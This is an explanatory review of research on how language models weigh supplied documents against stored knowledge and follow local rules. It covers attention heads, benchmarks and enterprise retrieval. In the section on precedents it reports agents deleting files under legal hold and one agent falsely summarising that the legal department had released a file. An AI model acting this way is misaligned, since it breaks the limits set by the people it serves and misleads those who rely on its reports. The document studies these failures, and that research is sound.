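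Suppose, with invented numbers, that the copying heads raise the score of "14" by 4, the recalling heads raise "30" by 3, and a late feed-forward layer raises "30" by another 2. Then "30" leads by 5 to 4 and has a probability of 73% if these are the only two possible answers. Without the feed-forward layer, "14" would lead by 4 to 3 and have that 73% probability instead.

A passage that contradicts what the model knows can support both the passage's answer and the model's own. In cases where GPT-2 XL answered "Paris", blocking the final token's attention to "Rome" in the false sentence made "Paris" more likely, as expected. Blocking its attention to "France" in the same sentence made "Paris" less likely, because the mention of France had helped the model recall the fact the sentence contradicted.

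When Jin and colleagues added a second passage that agreed with the model, GPT-2 XL gave its original answer 97.6% of the time, but it now copied the answer from that passage instead of drawing it out of the country's name. This is a possible mechanism for the confirmation bias that Xie and colleagues observed in much larger models. An assistant with both returns policies in its context may therefore copy "30" from the old page, with its training determining only which page it copies from.

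### Removing and amplifying heads

Jin and colleagues looked for the heads responsible by running a model on the normal prompt and again with the passage's answer blanked out. They then repeated the normal run, replacing one head's output with its output from the blanked run, and measured how far the balance between the two answers moved. They call the heads that favour the stored answer "memory heads" and those that favour the passage "context heads".

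Setting the outputs of some of these heads to zero had a large effect. Across eight models, the largest of them LLaMA2-13B, removing context heads raised the share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7% on average. Removing memory heads raised the share from the context from 50.3% to 88.8%. Jin and colleagues selected the heads using questions about capitals and then tried the same cuts on other subjects. These are the shares of answers from memory, before and after removing context heads:

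| Model | Capitals | Official languages | Countries | Continents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2% → 97.9% | 42.2% → 74.4% | 37.2% → 50.9% | 41.5% → 53.1% |
| GPT-J | 37.5% → 93.3% | 41.5% → 63.3% | 54.0% → 58.9% | 43.2% → 75.1% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 46.3% → 98.1% | 18.8% → 73.7% | 52.9% → 76.9% | 30.9% → 90.5% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the heads are universal. The direction of the change supports this, but its size does not always do so. GPT-J moved by 56 points on capitals but only 5 on countries. They also did not measure how removing the heads affected the models' other abilities. A context head copies false statements as readily as true ones, so removing it reduces over-compliance but increases memory override.

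Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, found a less intuitive mechanism in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. Their prompts had the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and GPT-2 continued with the copied word, "Google", in 96% of 10,000 cases. The two attention heads that contributed most to the true answer, "Apple", were in GPT-2's last two layers. They attended to "Google" and lowered its score rather than recalling "Apple".

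Ortu and colleagues multiplied by five the weight that these two heads gave to the copied word. This changed only two of GPT-2's 33,264 attention values, but the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. Changing three values in Pythia raised the share from 30% to 50%. Disabling GPT-2's two heads cut it from 4.13% to 0.65%. A model can therefore give its stored answer because something has suppressed the copied one, without any head having retrieved the fact.

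### Do heads divide cleanly into two kinds?

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated Ortu and colleagues' work and extended it to a newer model. They first had to repair the data, because GPT-2 completed only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts correctly even without the false statement. With the data repaired, the main findings held on both original models.

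In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found one attention head that strongly favoured the copied word, while support for the true one was spread over many heads. Disabling the copying head, or amplifying the two heads that most supported the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. They could not tell whether this model distributes the task over more heads or their method, which reads intermediate hidden states as if they were final ones, misses the heads that matter.

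The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the heads. Replacing the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?") raised the share of true answers from GPT-2 from 5% to 49.8%, with no change to the network. Amplifying the two heads as well almost eliminated copied answers, but about 1,400 of the 4,329 answers were then neither the true word nor the copied one. This is consistent with the heads suppressing the copied word without helping the model recall the true one.

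The results also varied by subject. More than half of the original prompts concerned cars or computers, where the product's name often reveals the maker, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". Amplifying the same two heads in GPT-2 made the model favor the true answer in those categories and in telecoms, but in every other category it still favored the copied word most of the time. Heads identified using prompts about car makers or capital cities may therefore play little role in answers about return periods.

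In a review of this literature, Jeripity Venkata distinguishes memory heads from context heads by their dominant function, not an exclusive one. The evidence seems to support no stronger claim. Jin and colleagues themselves note that the heads may do other work, such as tracking relations across a long text. The suppressing heads fit neither category well, because they support memory by reading the context.

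### What the feed-forward layers add

Jin and colleagues found that switching off late feed-forward layers barely changed GPT-2 XL's answers. Two later studies attribute a much larger role in memory override to those layers.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, examined Llama2-7B-chat on questions, summaries and reports written from data. Human annotators had marked which answers contained claims that the source documents contradicted or did not support. For the use of documents, the researchers took the 10% of context tokens that each head attended to most and measured how closely their hidden states resembled that of the token being written. For the use of stored knowledge, they compared the model's predictions just before and just after each feed-forward layer:

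$$P_n^{\,l}=\mathrm{JSD}\big(q(x_n^{\text{mid},\,l})\,\|\,q(x_n^{\,l})\big)$$

Here $q$ turns a hidden state into probabilities over the next token, and $x_n^{\text{mid},l}$ is the hidden state before the feed-forward layer. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

In the faulty answers, 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads scored lower on the use of documents, and the later feed-forward layers changed the predictions more. The heads whose scores best tracked the faults tended to be copying heads, though the correlation was moderate (0.41 to 0.46). Sun and colleagues also report that the model more often lost information these heads had retrieved than failed to attend to it. In the shop example, a head would have found "14", but later processing would have lost it.

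These are correlations, and $P$ measures only how much a layer changed the prediction, not whether a stored fact caused the change. To test for causation, the researchers took answers without faults, then added noise to the copying heads' attention and amplified the suspect feed-forward layers. Both changes made those answers less likely, and by more than the same changes to other heads and layers. This shows that damage to these parts can harm a grounded answer, but not that the layers' ordinary contribution caused the original faults.

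On the same kind of data, the combined scores detected faulty answers only slightly better than competing methods. For Llama2-7B, they ranked a faulty answer above a sound one 74.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for the best competing method.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, ran the test in the more informative direction, by turning feed-forward layers down. They worked mainly with LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and measured the share of a layer's $d_m$ neurons that are active:

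$$R^{\,l}=\frac{1}{d_m}\sum_{j=1}^{d_m}\mathbb{1}\,[\,a_j^{\,l}>0\,]$$

where $a_j^l$ is the activation of neuron $j$. Layers 20 to 29 were more active for answers that contradicted the document than for answers that agreed with it. When Huang and colleagues muted the most suspect layers, the contradicting answers became less likely. The comparison has a weakness, though. The answers came from asking the model with no document, so the "unfaithful" ones are simply closed-book answers that turned out to be wrong. The extra activity could be a mark of faulty recall as much as of memory winning over a document.

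When a correct document contradicted the answer the model gave without documents, muting eight layers cut repeats of the old answer from 10.9% to 6.3% and raised correct answers from 63.4% to 68.6%. Fine-tuning the model to use documents, without muting, brought repeats down to 7.0%, and combining the two brought them to 6.2%. Combining fine-tuning with muting randomly chosen layers gave 7.2%, so the choice of layers seems to matter, but only by about one percentage point.

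Muting also made the model worse at reading documents. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, and lower is better. After muting, the correct answer's perplexity rose from 7.35 to 46.89 with the document present and from 28.44 to 261.89 without it. The muted layers evidently hold more than stored facts. Muting ten or more of them sharply reduced the number of correct answers. Huang and colleagues contradict themselves about answers that already agreed with the document, reporting in one place that muting makes them more likely and in another that it makes them slightly less likely.

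The disagreement with Jin and colleagues may come from the tasks, since recalling a one-word capital is very different from writing a summary. The models also differ. None of these studies ran all three methods on the same model and questions, so the relative importance of attention heads and feed-forward layers remains an open question. The head and feed-forward interventions described here all used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and most used far smaller ones.

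*ReDeEP* and *ParamMute* also both assume that the document is correct, so over-compliance needs a separate explanation. Jeripity Venkata cites an experiment in which six models abandoned correct closed-book answers in over 60% of cases after reading passages, whether or not the passages were relevant. He attributes this to failing copying heads and overactive feed-forward layers. But those faults would make a model rely less on the passage and more on its memory, which is the opposite of what happened.

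### Does the model register the conflict?

Even when a model gives the wrong answer, its hidden states may contain a sign that a sentence contradicts what it learned. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) looked for this sign with a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input. The researchers fed a model facts and altered versions of them, one sentence at a time, and trained the probe to classify each sentence as original or altered.

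On held-out sentences from the same set, probes for three open models were 96.5% to 98.4% accurate. On three other question sets, accuracy fell to between 79.6% and 88.8%. The two kinds of sentence were generally further apart in deeper layers, although not at every step, and irrelevant text made the difference less clear. For the shop, this suggests checking "Returns within 14 days" on its own before adding it to a prompt with pages about gift cards.

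A probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model uses it. This probe may also have learned to detect something other than conflict. The altered facts were false, so it could have succeeded by detecting sentences that seem false or unusual, and it could then miss a true local rule about an obscure shop, which may seem neither. When the probe's predictions were fed into a system trained to attend to conflicting sentences, one model scored 74.4 on a test of using documents, compared with 60.3 when the predictions were random. Developers can therefore use the signal, but a model without this training may still not use it.

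As the training increased attention to the marked sentences, accuracy rose at first and then fell. This is consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding that a model can attend to the right words and still lose the information in them.

### How training sets the balance

Training reinforces whatever helps predict the next token, which includes both copying from the context and recalling from the weights. If a page names a shop's owner in its first line, copying is the easiest way to predict the name further down. If thousands of pages give the same return period, the model can recall it without help from the page. Copying works better for rare facts, and also for facts on which the training pages disagree, because any single stored answer to those will often be wrong.

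*How training data shapes parametric vs. in-context knowledge arbitration* (2025) studies how features of the training data affect whether a model relies on stored knowledge or the context. It looks in particular at repetition, inconsistency and skew (a few facts appear very often and most hardly at all). By Jeripity Venkata's account, it found that models rely on stored knowledge for facts they have learned with high confidence and on the context for new ones. That would suit a shop whose rule is new to the model, but less so if the rule looks like a familiar one with a different number.

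Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a finished model. They asked LLaMA3-8B-Instruct each question five times with no document, then supplied a correct document that contradicted its most frequent answer. The model repeated that answer in about 3% of cases when it had given it only once in five attempts, and more often when it had given it more consistently. Larger models, which can store more, also kept their stored answers more often. On ConFiQA, a set of questions with deliberately altered passages, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave its stored answer 17.2% of the time and Qwen2.5-14B 32.9%.

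Instruction tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on example requests and good responses, also affects how much the model relies on supplied text that conflicts with what it knows. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found that this reliance increases at first, as one would expect, but then declines as tuning continues, even while scores on standard benchmarks keep rising. They trace the decline to training examples whose passage agrees with what the model already knows. The model can answer these from its weights, so training strengthens its tendency to do that even when a document is present. A developer who uses only benchmark scores to decide when to stop tuning could therefore choose a version that is better at most tasks but worse at reading a returns policy that contradicts its training.

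## Why do models break local rules they have just read?

The experiments so far mostly changed one fact, such as the number of days in the shop's policy. But company documents also contain rules about how to do a task. Suppose the shop's returns manual says that the 14 days run from delivery, that sale items earn store credit, that refunds above £100 need a manager's approval, and that every reply must begin with the return number. A customer writes, "I'd like my money back for these boots."

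The assistant now has to find four rules that the message doesn't mention, work out which apply to the boots, and follow those at every step, from counting the days to wording the reply. It also has to avoid the procedure it learned from thousands of other shops, which is to refund the customer's card. If it gets the 14 days right but refunds the card for a pair of sale boots, it has still broken the policy.

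### Rules scattered through a long document

In February 2026, Dou, Zhang and colleagues released CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks based on 500 contexts that experts wrote or assembled. Some contexts are invented, such as the legal system of a fictional country. Others alter real material, such as a scientific definition or a technical specification, and the rest come from specialist or very recent sources. Each context contains everything the model needs, so failures can't be due to poor search. Without the contexts, the model they tested solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

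Each task has its own list of yes-or-no checks, 16.6 on average, covering facts, calculations, procedure, completeness and format. A language model, GPT-5.1, applies them. If $r_k$ is 1 when the answer passes check $k$ and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$\text{solved}=\prod_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

so one failed check fails the task. GPT-5.1 was the best of the ten models tested and solved 23.7% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%, and the average was 17.2%.

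Dou and colleagues labelled 55.3% of GPT-5.1's failures "context ignored", 61.5% "context misused" and 35.3% format errors, and a single answer could have more than one label. Stronger models generally ignored the context less often (Doubao 1.6, one of the weakest, did so in 66.3% of its failures), but misuse stayed between 60% and 66% for all ten models.

One of their examples shows that a failed answer can still be partly correct. The model was given a manual for a fleet of delivery drones. An operator then asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and told the model to bypass the safety checks with a function that isn't in the manual. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function and offered a safe alternative. But it left out the airspace request that the manual requires, and it didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. The answer passed two of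 the four grading checks.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that many failures are near misses. In their runs, GPT-5.1 passed 76% of the individual checks but only 22.55% of the tasks. It failed 281 tasks by exactly one check, and three quarters of those missed checks concerned what they call local specifications, meaning rules about an answer's form, order, validation or required actions. In one of their examples, a model has to log anomalies in a stream of events, and the context prescribes an exact warning label for a skipped event number. A model that spots the gap but leaves out the label produces an invalid log.

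Only 23.3% of these specifications could be inferred from the user's request, although 95.5% could be traced to the task's context. This may explain why better search helped so little. Zhong and colleagues tried twelve methods that retrieved or reorganised the context, or had the model criticise its own answer, and none beat the plain prompt by more than one percentage point. A search for "boots refund" would find the shop's refund rule, but probably not the line about return numbers at the front of the manual.

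Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write out every requirement before answering, and its lists covered 94.4% of the specification checks. With the list in its prompt and extra steps to check and repair its draft against the list, the model solved 28.14% of the tasks. The benefit came from having the right rules, because scores fell below those of the plain prompt when the researchers shuffled the lists so that tasks got the wrong ones. But the model still failed more than 70% of the tasks after listing nearly all of the specifications, so overlooking rules can explain only part of the problem.

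Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got a similar improvement with a different method in *From Context to Skills*. They had copies of a model set one another practice tasks on a context and write down what they learned. This raised GPT-5.1's score from 21.1% to 25.8%. In October, *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) still listed Zhong and colleagues' 28.1% as the best reported result on CL-bench. These scores come from GPT-5.1 and models of about the same age, so they are a poor guide to how the leading models of late 2026 would perform.

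CL-bench also can't show how often training causes the failures. Only some of its contexts contradict anything a model has learned, and a model reading about an invented programming language has no usual procedure to fall back on. The all-or-nothing score counts a broken rule, a missing detail and a formatting slip as the same failure. The "context misused" category doesn't identify the cause either, since a model can misapply a rule because of poor arithmetic or habit.

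### Three rules for the same task

To separate obedience from habit, researchers need to change the rule and keep everything else the same. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ICLWorld*, did this with 160 tasks, 110 on a computer and 50 with a simulated two-armed robot. Every task has three versions of its rule, with the same goal and starting situation but different required behaviour:

| Goal | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
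|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite three customer notifications | First letter lower case, the rest capitals | First letter a capital, the rest lower case | Capitalise every word |
| Mark the title of a revised document | [r8] Title | Title [r8] | r8 - Title |
| Open one safe cell on each Minesweeper board | Smallest sum of neighbouring clues | Most unopened neighbours | Nearest the upper-left corner |
| Set two drawers | Open only the upper one | Open only the lower one | Open both |

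An agent that always capitalises notifications in its usual way can satisfy at most one of the three rules in the first row. If researchers tested only that rule, they would mistake the agent's habit for following the rule. An agent that satisfies all three must have changed its capitalisation to fit each rule.

Liu and colleagues built all 30 environments, including messaging, banking and shopping applications, so that none could have been in the models' training data. The agent receives the rule either as text or as a video of someone applying it without stating it. A program then checks the final state of the application or the simulated objects, and the run succeeds only if the agent has reached the goal under the rule it was given.

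In the main experiment, which used only version C, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 82% of computer runs and GPT-6 Astra on 76%. With the rule given as text, the other four models succeeded on 24% to 36%. Claude did equally well with text and video. Longer tasks were harder, even for the best models. With text rules, Claude succeeded on 97.2% of tasks that applied the rule to several objects in one application, but on only 59.5% of tasks that used it as one part of a workflow across several applications.

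Liu and colleagues then ran two further tests on a subset of 37 computer tasks and 17 robot tasks, using GPT-6 Astra and two weaker models but not Claude Opus 5.5. One test withheld the rule, to see how often an agent would meet version C by chance. The other gave each agent all three versions in separate runs, as videos. The results for the computer tasks were:

| Model | No rule | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | All three |
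|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.4% | 48.6% | 48.6% | 75.7% | 37.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.1% | 29.7% | 27.0% | 21.6% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.7% | 29.7% | 24.3% | 8.1% | 8.1% |

Without the rule, no model succeeded on a robot task, and the few successes on computer tasks came from sensible guesses. In one task, all three models merged conflicting records by keeping the newest value in each field, which the rule happened to require.

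GPT-6 Astra solved 14 of the 37 tasks (37.8%) under all three versions, half as many as the 28 it solved under version C. Habit may not explain the whole drop, because versions A and B may have been harder to carry out. Astra solved 18 tasks under each of them, so it could not have solved more than 18 under all three. Still, a developer who had tested only version C would have thought the agent reliable on all 28 tasks, even though it failed at least one of the other versions in half of them.

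The clearest signs of habit come from individual tasks. In the number puzzle 2048, models succeeded far more often when the rule was to maximise the score, a common aim in that game, than when it was to keep the largest tile in a corner. When labelling the difficulty of programming problems, they followed rules based on the number of examples visible on the screen more often than a rule based on whether the problem's ID was odd or even. The screen may have affected the labelling results more than training did, because it suggested rules about examples but not the rule about IDs.

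Another comparison tested whether agents had learned the rule or were just copying the video. On 13 tasks where the video showed the whole job, the four weaker models succeeded 84.6% of the time when the situation matched the video exactly, but only 46.2% of the time when the items were different. Claude and Astra stayed above 85% on average. They also did about as well in an unfamiliar application with a different layout, so the leading agents seem to learn a rule they can apply elsewhere.

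A much simpler experiment gives weaker evidence of habit. In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) described penalty shootouts to 14 models and asked who had won. In one version a team scores by missing the net, in another the team with the fewest points wins, and in a third the players shoot the net at the ball. Every version requires the same few steps of counting. Both reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored 100% on every version. The weaker group of ordinary models scored 93.7% under the normal rules and 84.6% when misses counted, while Gemma 2 27B fell from 81% to 48%.

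This drop is consistent with the models scoring the game they knew. But the other group of ordinary models did slightly better when the lowest score won (99.2%) than under the normal rules (98.8%), so reversing a rule does not always hurt performance. Albright and colleagues found that models were less certain when they answered wrongly, and acknowledge that such errors could be due to chance rather than a bias towards the real game.

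They also report that scores fell when the prompt included three solved examples, even for the reasoning models. But the comparison is not fair, because all four questions in those prompts, including the one the model had to answer, came from the half of the questions that models had found harder.

### Knowing the rule and carrying it out

An agent that breaks a rule may have misunderstood it, or understood it and failed to act on it. To tell these apart, Liu and colleagues asked each agent a multiple-choice question about the rule after the agent watched the video and before it acted. They asked in a separate copy of the conversation so that answering could not remind the agent of the rule during the task.

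For the computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of these questions correctly but succeeded on only 57.7% of the matching runs. For the robot tasks, it answered 98.0% correctly and succeeded on 19.6% of the runs. GLM-5.3-Flash answered every robot question correctly and succeeded on 5.9% of the runs. Agents rarely succeeded after giving a wrong answer.

The robot figures are weak evidence about whether models follow rules. In one run, Astra knew the order for loading four coloured blocks into a box and began with the right one, but the block didn't settle into place. Astra tried repeatedly to pick it up again, then gave up. It gave up in 76% of its failed robot runs, which suggests that it usually knew it had not done what the rule required. Reminding an agent like this of the rule would not help, because it needs better control of the arm.

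Physical skill can't explain the gap on a computer, and the partial scores from the main experiment suggest that agents don't usually apply the rule correctly and then fail at a later step of a long workflow. Failed runs earned credit if the agent had handled some of the objects correctly or, in the longer tasks, had completed the step that involved the rule. Only about 27% of the failed computer runs by Claude and Astra earned any credit, so in most failures the agents either never reached that step or got it wrong.

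Choosing a rule from a list is also easier than stating it unaided, so the multiple-choice scores may overstate how well the agents understood. Zhong and colleagues' experiment avoids this weakness because GPT-5.1 had to write the rules out itself. The lists covered 94.4% of the specification checks, but the finished answers passed roughly 70% to 85% of them, depending on the type. The pass rate was 85.0% for validation and unusual cases (the most common type), 74.6% for rules about the order of items, and 73.3% for rules requiring an exact phrase. The last two types allow no near equivalents, which may be why models break such rules even when they have understood them.

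### Company policy in customer service

Customer-service agents face all of these difficulties while a customer presses them for an exception. The τ-bench tests give an agent a company's policy and the tools to change the company's records, and another model plays the customer. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the original version had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. τ²-bench added telecom support in 2025, and τ³-bench followed in March 2026 with corrected tasks and a banking section that depends more on documents.

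The tests compare the company's records at the end of the conversation with the records that a correct agent would have left. A companion measure, written pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent attempts at the same task. For an agent that succeeds on a task with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass}^k=p^k$$

An agent that gets a refund right 90% of the time would get it right eight times in a row only 43% of the time. The second figure is more useful for a shop that handles the same request every day.

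Princeton University's *Benchmark* lists 24 of the 50 original airline tasks as faulty, with wrong answer keys, contradictory policies or ambiguous descriptions, so an agent could fail one of them by following the policy correctly. Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* compares how often eleven agents completed the remaining 26 tasks with how well they complied with the policy. As of June 2026, completion ranged from 44.6% to 83.1% and compliance scores from 0.78 to 0.99.

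The agent with the best compliance score, 0.99, still failed more than a fifth of its tasks, so most of its failures probably weren't caused by breaking the rules. Another agent completed 72.3% of its tasks with a compliance score of 0.86, while one that completed 59.2% scored 0.92. A developer choosing between those two would need both figures. Comparing final records can also miss violations that leave no trace in them, such as changing a booking without first asking the customer to confirm.

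### When a correct decision leads to a violation

Suppose the shop's assistant accepts a late return because a manager has approved an exception. Two customers later, someone asks for a late return without a manager's approval. The assistant's earlier decision is still in its context, and the assistant may treat it as a precedent.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, measured this in 13 open models small enough to run on a single graphics card. Each model worked through ten requests, such as requests to delete old files. The seventh file was under an active legal hold, so the agent should have kept it. In one set of runs, the third file was a look-alike, a file whose legal hold had been lifted and which the agent could therefore delete. In the other set it was an ordinary file, and everything else was the same. The effect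 of the precedent is the difference in the rate of violations at the seventh file:

$$\Delta=\Pr[\text{violation}\mid\text{look-alike}]-\Pr[\text{violation}\mid\text{ordinary file}]$$

The researchers ran the same experiment with refunds above an approval limit and with software packages that were still in use. Across the three kinds of request, the worst affected model, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, broke the rule in 84 of 1,536 runs after an ordinary item and in 813 after a look-alike. Qwen3.5-9B broke it in 1 of 192 runs after an ordinary item and in 45 after a look-alike. All 13 models had more violations after the look-alike, although for two of the least affected, Gemma-4-E4B and Seed-OSS-36B, the difference could be due to chance.

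To find the cause, Tian and colleagues edited the agents' histories so that the earlier decision was to skip the look-alike instead of deleting it. The agents then became more likely to skip the restricted file too. The same change to an ordinary file had about a fifth of the effect. The agents were therefore copying what they had done with a similar item. In the same way, a correct refusal might lead an agent to refuse a later request it should grant.

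This failure differs from the one in ICLWorld, where agents usually identified the rule and then failed to carry it out. When Tian and colleagues asked for a one-word verdict before each action, most of the models that went on to release a restricted item had written "ALLOWED". One agent wrote in its closing summary that the legal department had released the file, but the department had released only the earlier file. Yet in the two models examined with a probe, the hidden states distinguished restricted items from ordinary ones just as well after a precedent as without one, so the information was present but did not determine the verdict.

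Writing each item's status beside it, wherever the item appeared, removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested. For the shop, this suggests giving the assistant an explicit field such as "manager's approval: none" with each request, instead of having it infer approval from the order notes. Tian and colleagues point out that a system with reliable status fields could block the forbidden action without relying on the model.

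The main experiment never stated the restrictions as rules, so the agents had to infer from each item's record that it was off limits, which is harder than following a written policy. But a smaller test on τ²-bench's telecom tasks gave agents a written rule against lifting a phone line's suspension after the contract has ended. All four models in that test broke the rule more often just after correctly lifting another suspension than after making a different permitted change. These models were also allowed to reason before acting, unlike those in the main experiment. The largest model in the study had 36 billion parameters, and much larger models may be less susceptible.

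This failure would be hard to find in an audit because every step before the violation is correct. Repeating a request also raises the chance of at least one violation. When the researchers sent the same request ten times, each in a new session, the worst affected model released the restricted item at least once in about three quarters of cases.

### Applying a rule where it does not belong

A model can also follow a rule too readily, as when the assistant says that the shop's own 14-day limit applies at most shops. A superseded policy can similarly mislead the model with a rule that was once valid at the shop.

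In September 2026, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, introduced FakeContext-Bench, a set of 3,500 questions in which the prompt presents an invented or pseudoscientific rule with several worked examples and then asks about the real world. In one, a user explains a personal theory of mechanics in which the average net force on a moving object is its mass times its final velocity, divided by the time. Three examples follow this formula. The user then asks for the actual average net force on a real 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The theory and standard physics give different answers:

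$$F_{\text{theory}}=\frac{4\times 18}{3}=24\ \text{N}\qquad\qquad F_{\text{real}}=\frac{4\times(18-12)}{3}=8\ \text{N}$$

An answer of 24 shows that the model learned the rule from the examples and applied it where it doesn't hold. Li and colleagues count such answers as $N_C$ and the correct ones as $N_R$, and define

$$\text{Reality Rate}=\frac{N_R}{N_R+N_C}$$

Like the memorisation ratio, this rate leaves out answers that match neither source. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of the six leading models tested, at 55.1%. Four others scored between 37% and 45%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 13.6%. Li and colleagues did not test a Claude model or GPT-6.

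The worked examples hurt performance the most. In a family of smaller Qwen3 models, removing them raised the Reality Rate by about 30 percentage points on average, while removing only the statement of the theory raised it by 7.5. An assistant might therefore be more likely to misapply the shop's policy after seeing several past cases that followed it than after reading the policy alone.

The benchmark's scores probably overstate how often models misjudge the scope of a genuine local rule. In the mechanics example, the user says the theory applies to real objects, gives three answers based on it, and leaves a blank for the fourth. A model could reasonably conclude that the user wants the pattern continued, even though the question asks for the actual force. The benchmark's rules are also false, whereas the shop's 14-day limit is true within the shop. A model that learned to reject false theories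 might still apply a true rule in the wrong place. And in a real system, the model may not be the right component to decide whether a rule applies.

Training a model to follow the context more closely can make this error more common. Symbol Tuning, one such method, replaces meaningful labels in training examples with arbitrary symbols, so the model has to work out the rule from the examples alone. With this training, Qwen3-14B's score on a general test of learning from examples rose from 72.3% to 77.2%, but its Reality Rate fell from 24.1% to 8.3%. Li and colleagues then trained the same model on pairs of prompts in which the demonstrated rule applied to only one. This raised the general test score to 78.4% and the Reality Rate to 36.9%, although the model still gave the false theory's answer to 55% of the questions.

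## What goes wrong in a company's own documents?

In most of the experiments on rules, the researchers gave the model the right rule. An assistant that works from a company's files has to find the rule first, and it may find several versions. The shop's 14-day policy might be on the staff wiki, the 30-day policy in a shared folder and a proposal for 21 days in a recent email. A chat message from the owner might also extend the new limit to gifts. Staff would know which to follow, but an assistant may not be able to tell from the documents.

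### Why a search confuses old and new policies

Embedding search usually measures how close two vectors are by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u^{\top}v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For EnterpriseRAG-Bench, Sun and colleagues took 1,000 documents at random from each of three collections and averaged each document's similarity to its ten nearest neighbours. The average was 0.83 in the files of their synthetic company, and also 0.83 in real files from Onyx, the AI software company where the lead authors work. In a collection of web pages it was 0.69.

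Many of a company's documents cover the same products, customers and projects, so the one a search should find closely resembles many others. This problem gets worse as a collection grows. When Sun and colleagues enlarged their collection in steps from 5,000 documents to about 512,000, each document's closest matches became more similar to it, and both keyword and embedding search found a smaller share of the correct documents in their top ten results.

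The figure of 0.83 describes ordinary neighbours, such as two tickets about one project. Two versions of a policy will usually be closer still, and that limits how far any query can separate them. If the query $q$ and the documents $a$ and $b$ have vectors of length 1, then

$$|q^{\top}a-q^{\top}b|\;\le\;\|a-b\|=\sqrt{2-2\,a^{\top}b}$$

If the two policies have a similarity of 0.99, their scores for any query can differ by at most 0.14, and at 0.999 the limit is 0.045. The gap is normally much smaller, because it depends on how closely the query relates to what distinguishes the documents. "How long do I have to return these shoes?" contains nothing about which policy is in force, so an extra mention of shoes on the old page can be enough to rank that page first.

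Adding "current" to the query may not help, since the old page was also current when someone wrote it. Keyword search has the same weakness, because the two pages share nearly all their words. Sorting by date only partly helps, because someone may have re-saved the old policy last week, and the 21-day proposal is newer than the policy in force.

### Conflicting and missing information in a synthetic company

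Sun and colleagues planted superseded documents in their collection deliberately. A language model copied a document to another place in the files and changed some of its facts, sometimes turning it into a different kind of record. The model then wrote questions that required working out which version had replaced the other. Sun and colleagues also moved 8% of all documents to the wrong folders. GPT-5.4, which wrote the answers, also graded them, with these results:

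| Type of question | Number | BM25 | Embedding search | Agent with command-line tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document, some shared wording | 175 | 79.4% | 50.3% | 65.7% |
| One document, little shared wording | 125 | 44.8% | 32.8% | 42.4% |
| Distant parts of one document | 40 | 85.0% | 57.5% | 75.0% |
| Several documents from one project | 40 | 60.0% | 52.5% | 37.5% |
| Many similar documents, only one meeting every condition | 30 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
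| Conflicting versions | 20 | 90.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Every relevant document needed | 20 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| Informal or off-topic documents | 20 | 85.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Broad questions about the company | 10 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Answer absent from the files | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 correctly answered 18 of the 20 questions about conflicting versions with BM25 and 12 with embedding search. Neither method detects which version is newer. BM25 probably did better because it found more of the gold documents (82.5% against 55.0%), which let GPT-5.4 compare the versions. However, 20 questions are too few to establish small differences, and their wording may have prompted the model to look for a later version.

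The worst results came from questions that needed every relevant document, because Sun and colleagues had spread the facts over groups of up to ten. A shop could easily have the same problem if its time limit for returns, the exception for sale items and the extension for gifts are in three different places. An assistant that finds only two of them can give a wrong answer without contradicting anything it has read.

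GPT-5.4's perfect score on questions about absent information is encouraging. A model wrote these questions by exploring the files and adjusting each question until its answer was just outside them, so a search would still return plausible pages. But the company is fictional, so GPT-5.4 had little knowledge from training that it could use to fill the gap. Questions about return periods are harder, because training supplies a believable answer.

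### Authority, jargon and access

Chat threads and emails make up about 80% of the synthetic company's documents, and wiki pages about 1%. Sun and colleagues chose these proportions to resemble a real company, where people discuss a rule far more often than they write it down officially. Employees learn which sources to trust. They may know that the owner's messages override the wiki, or that nobody has used a certain folder since the shop moved. Better search can't find this knowledge if no document records it.

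EnterpriseRAG-Bench provides little evidence about cases where an informal message overrules an official page, because its conflict questions rarely involve them. Of the 38 gold documents for those questions, 22 were wiki pages or shared files and only one was a chat thread.

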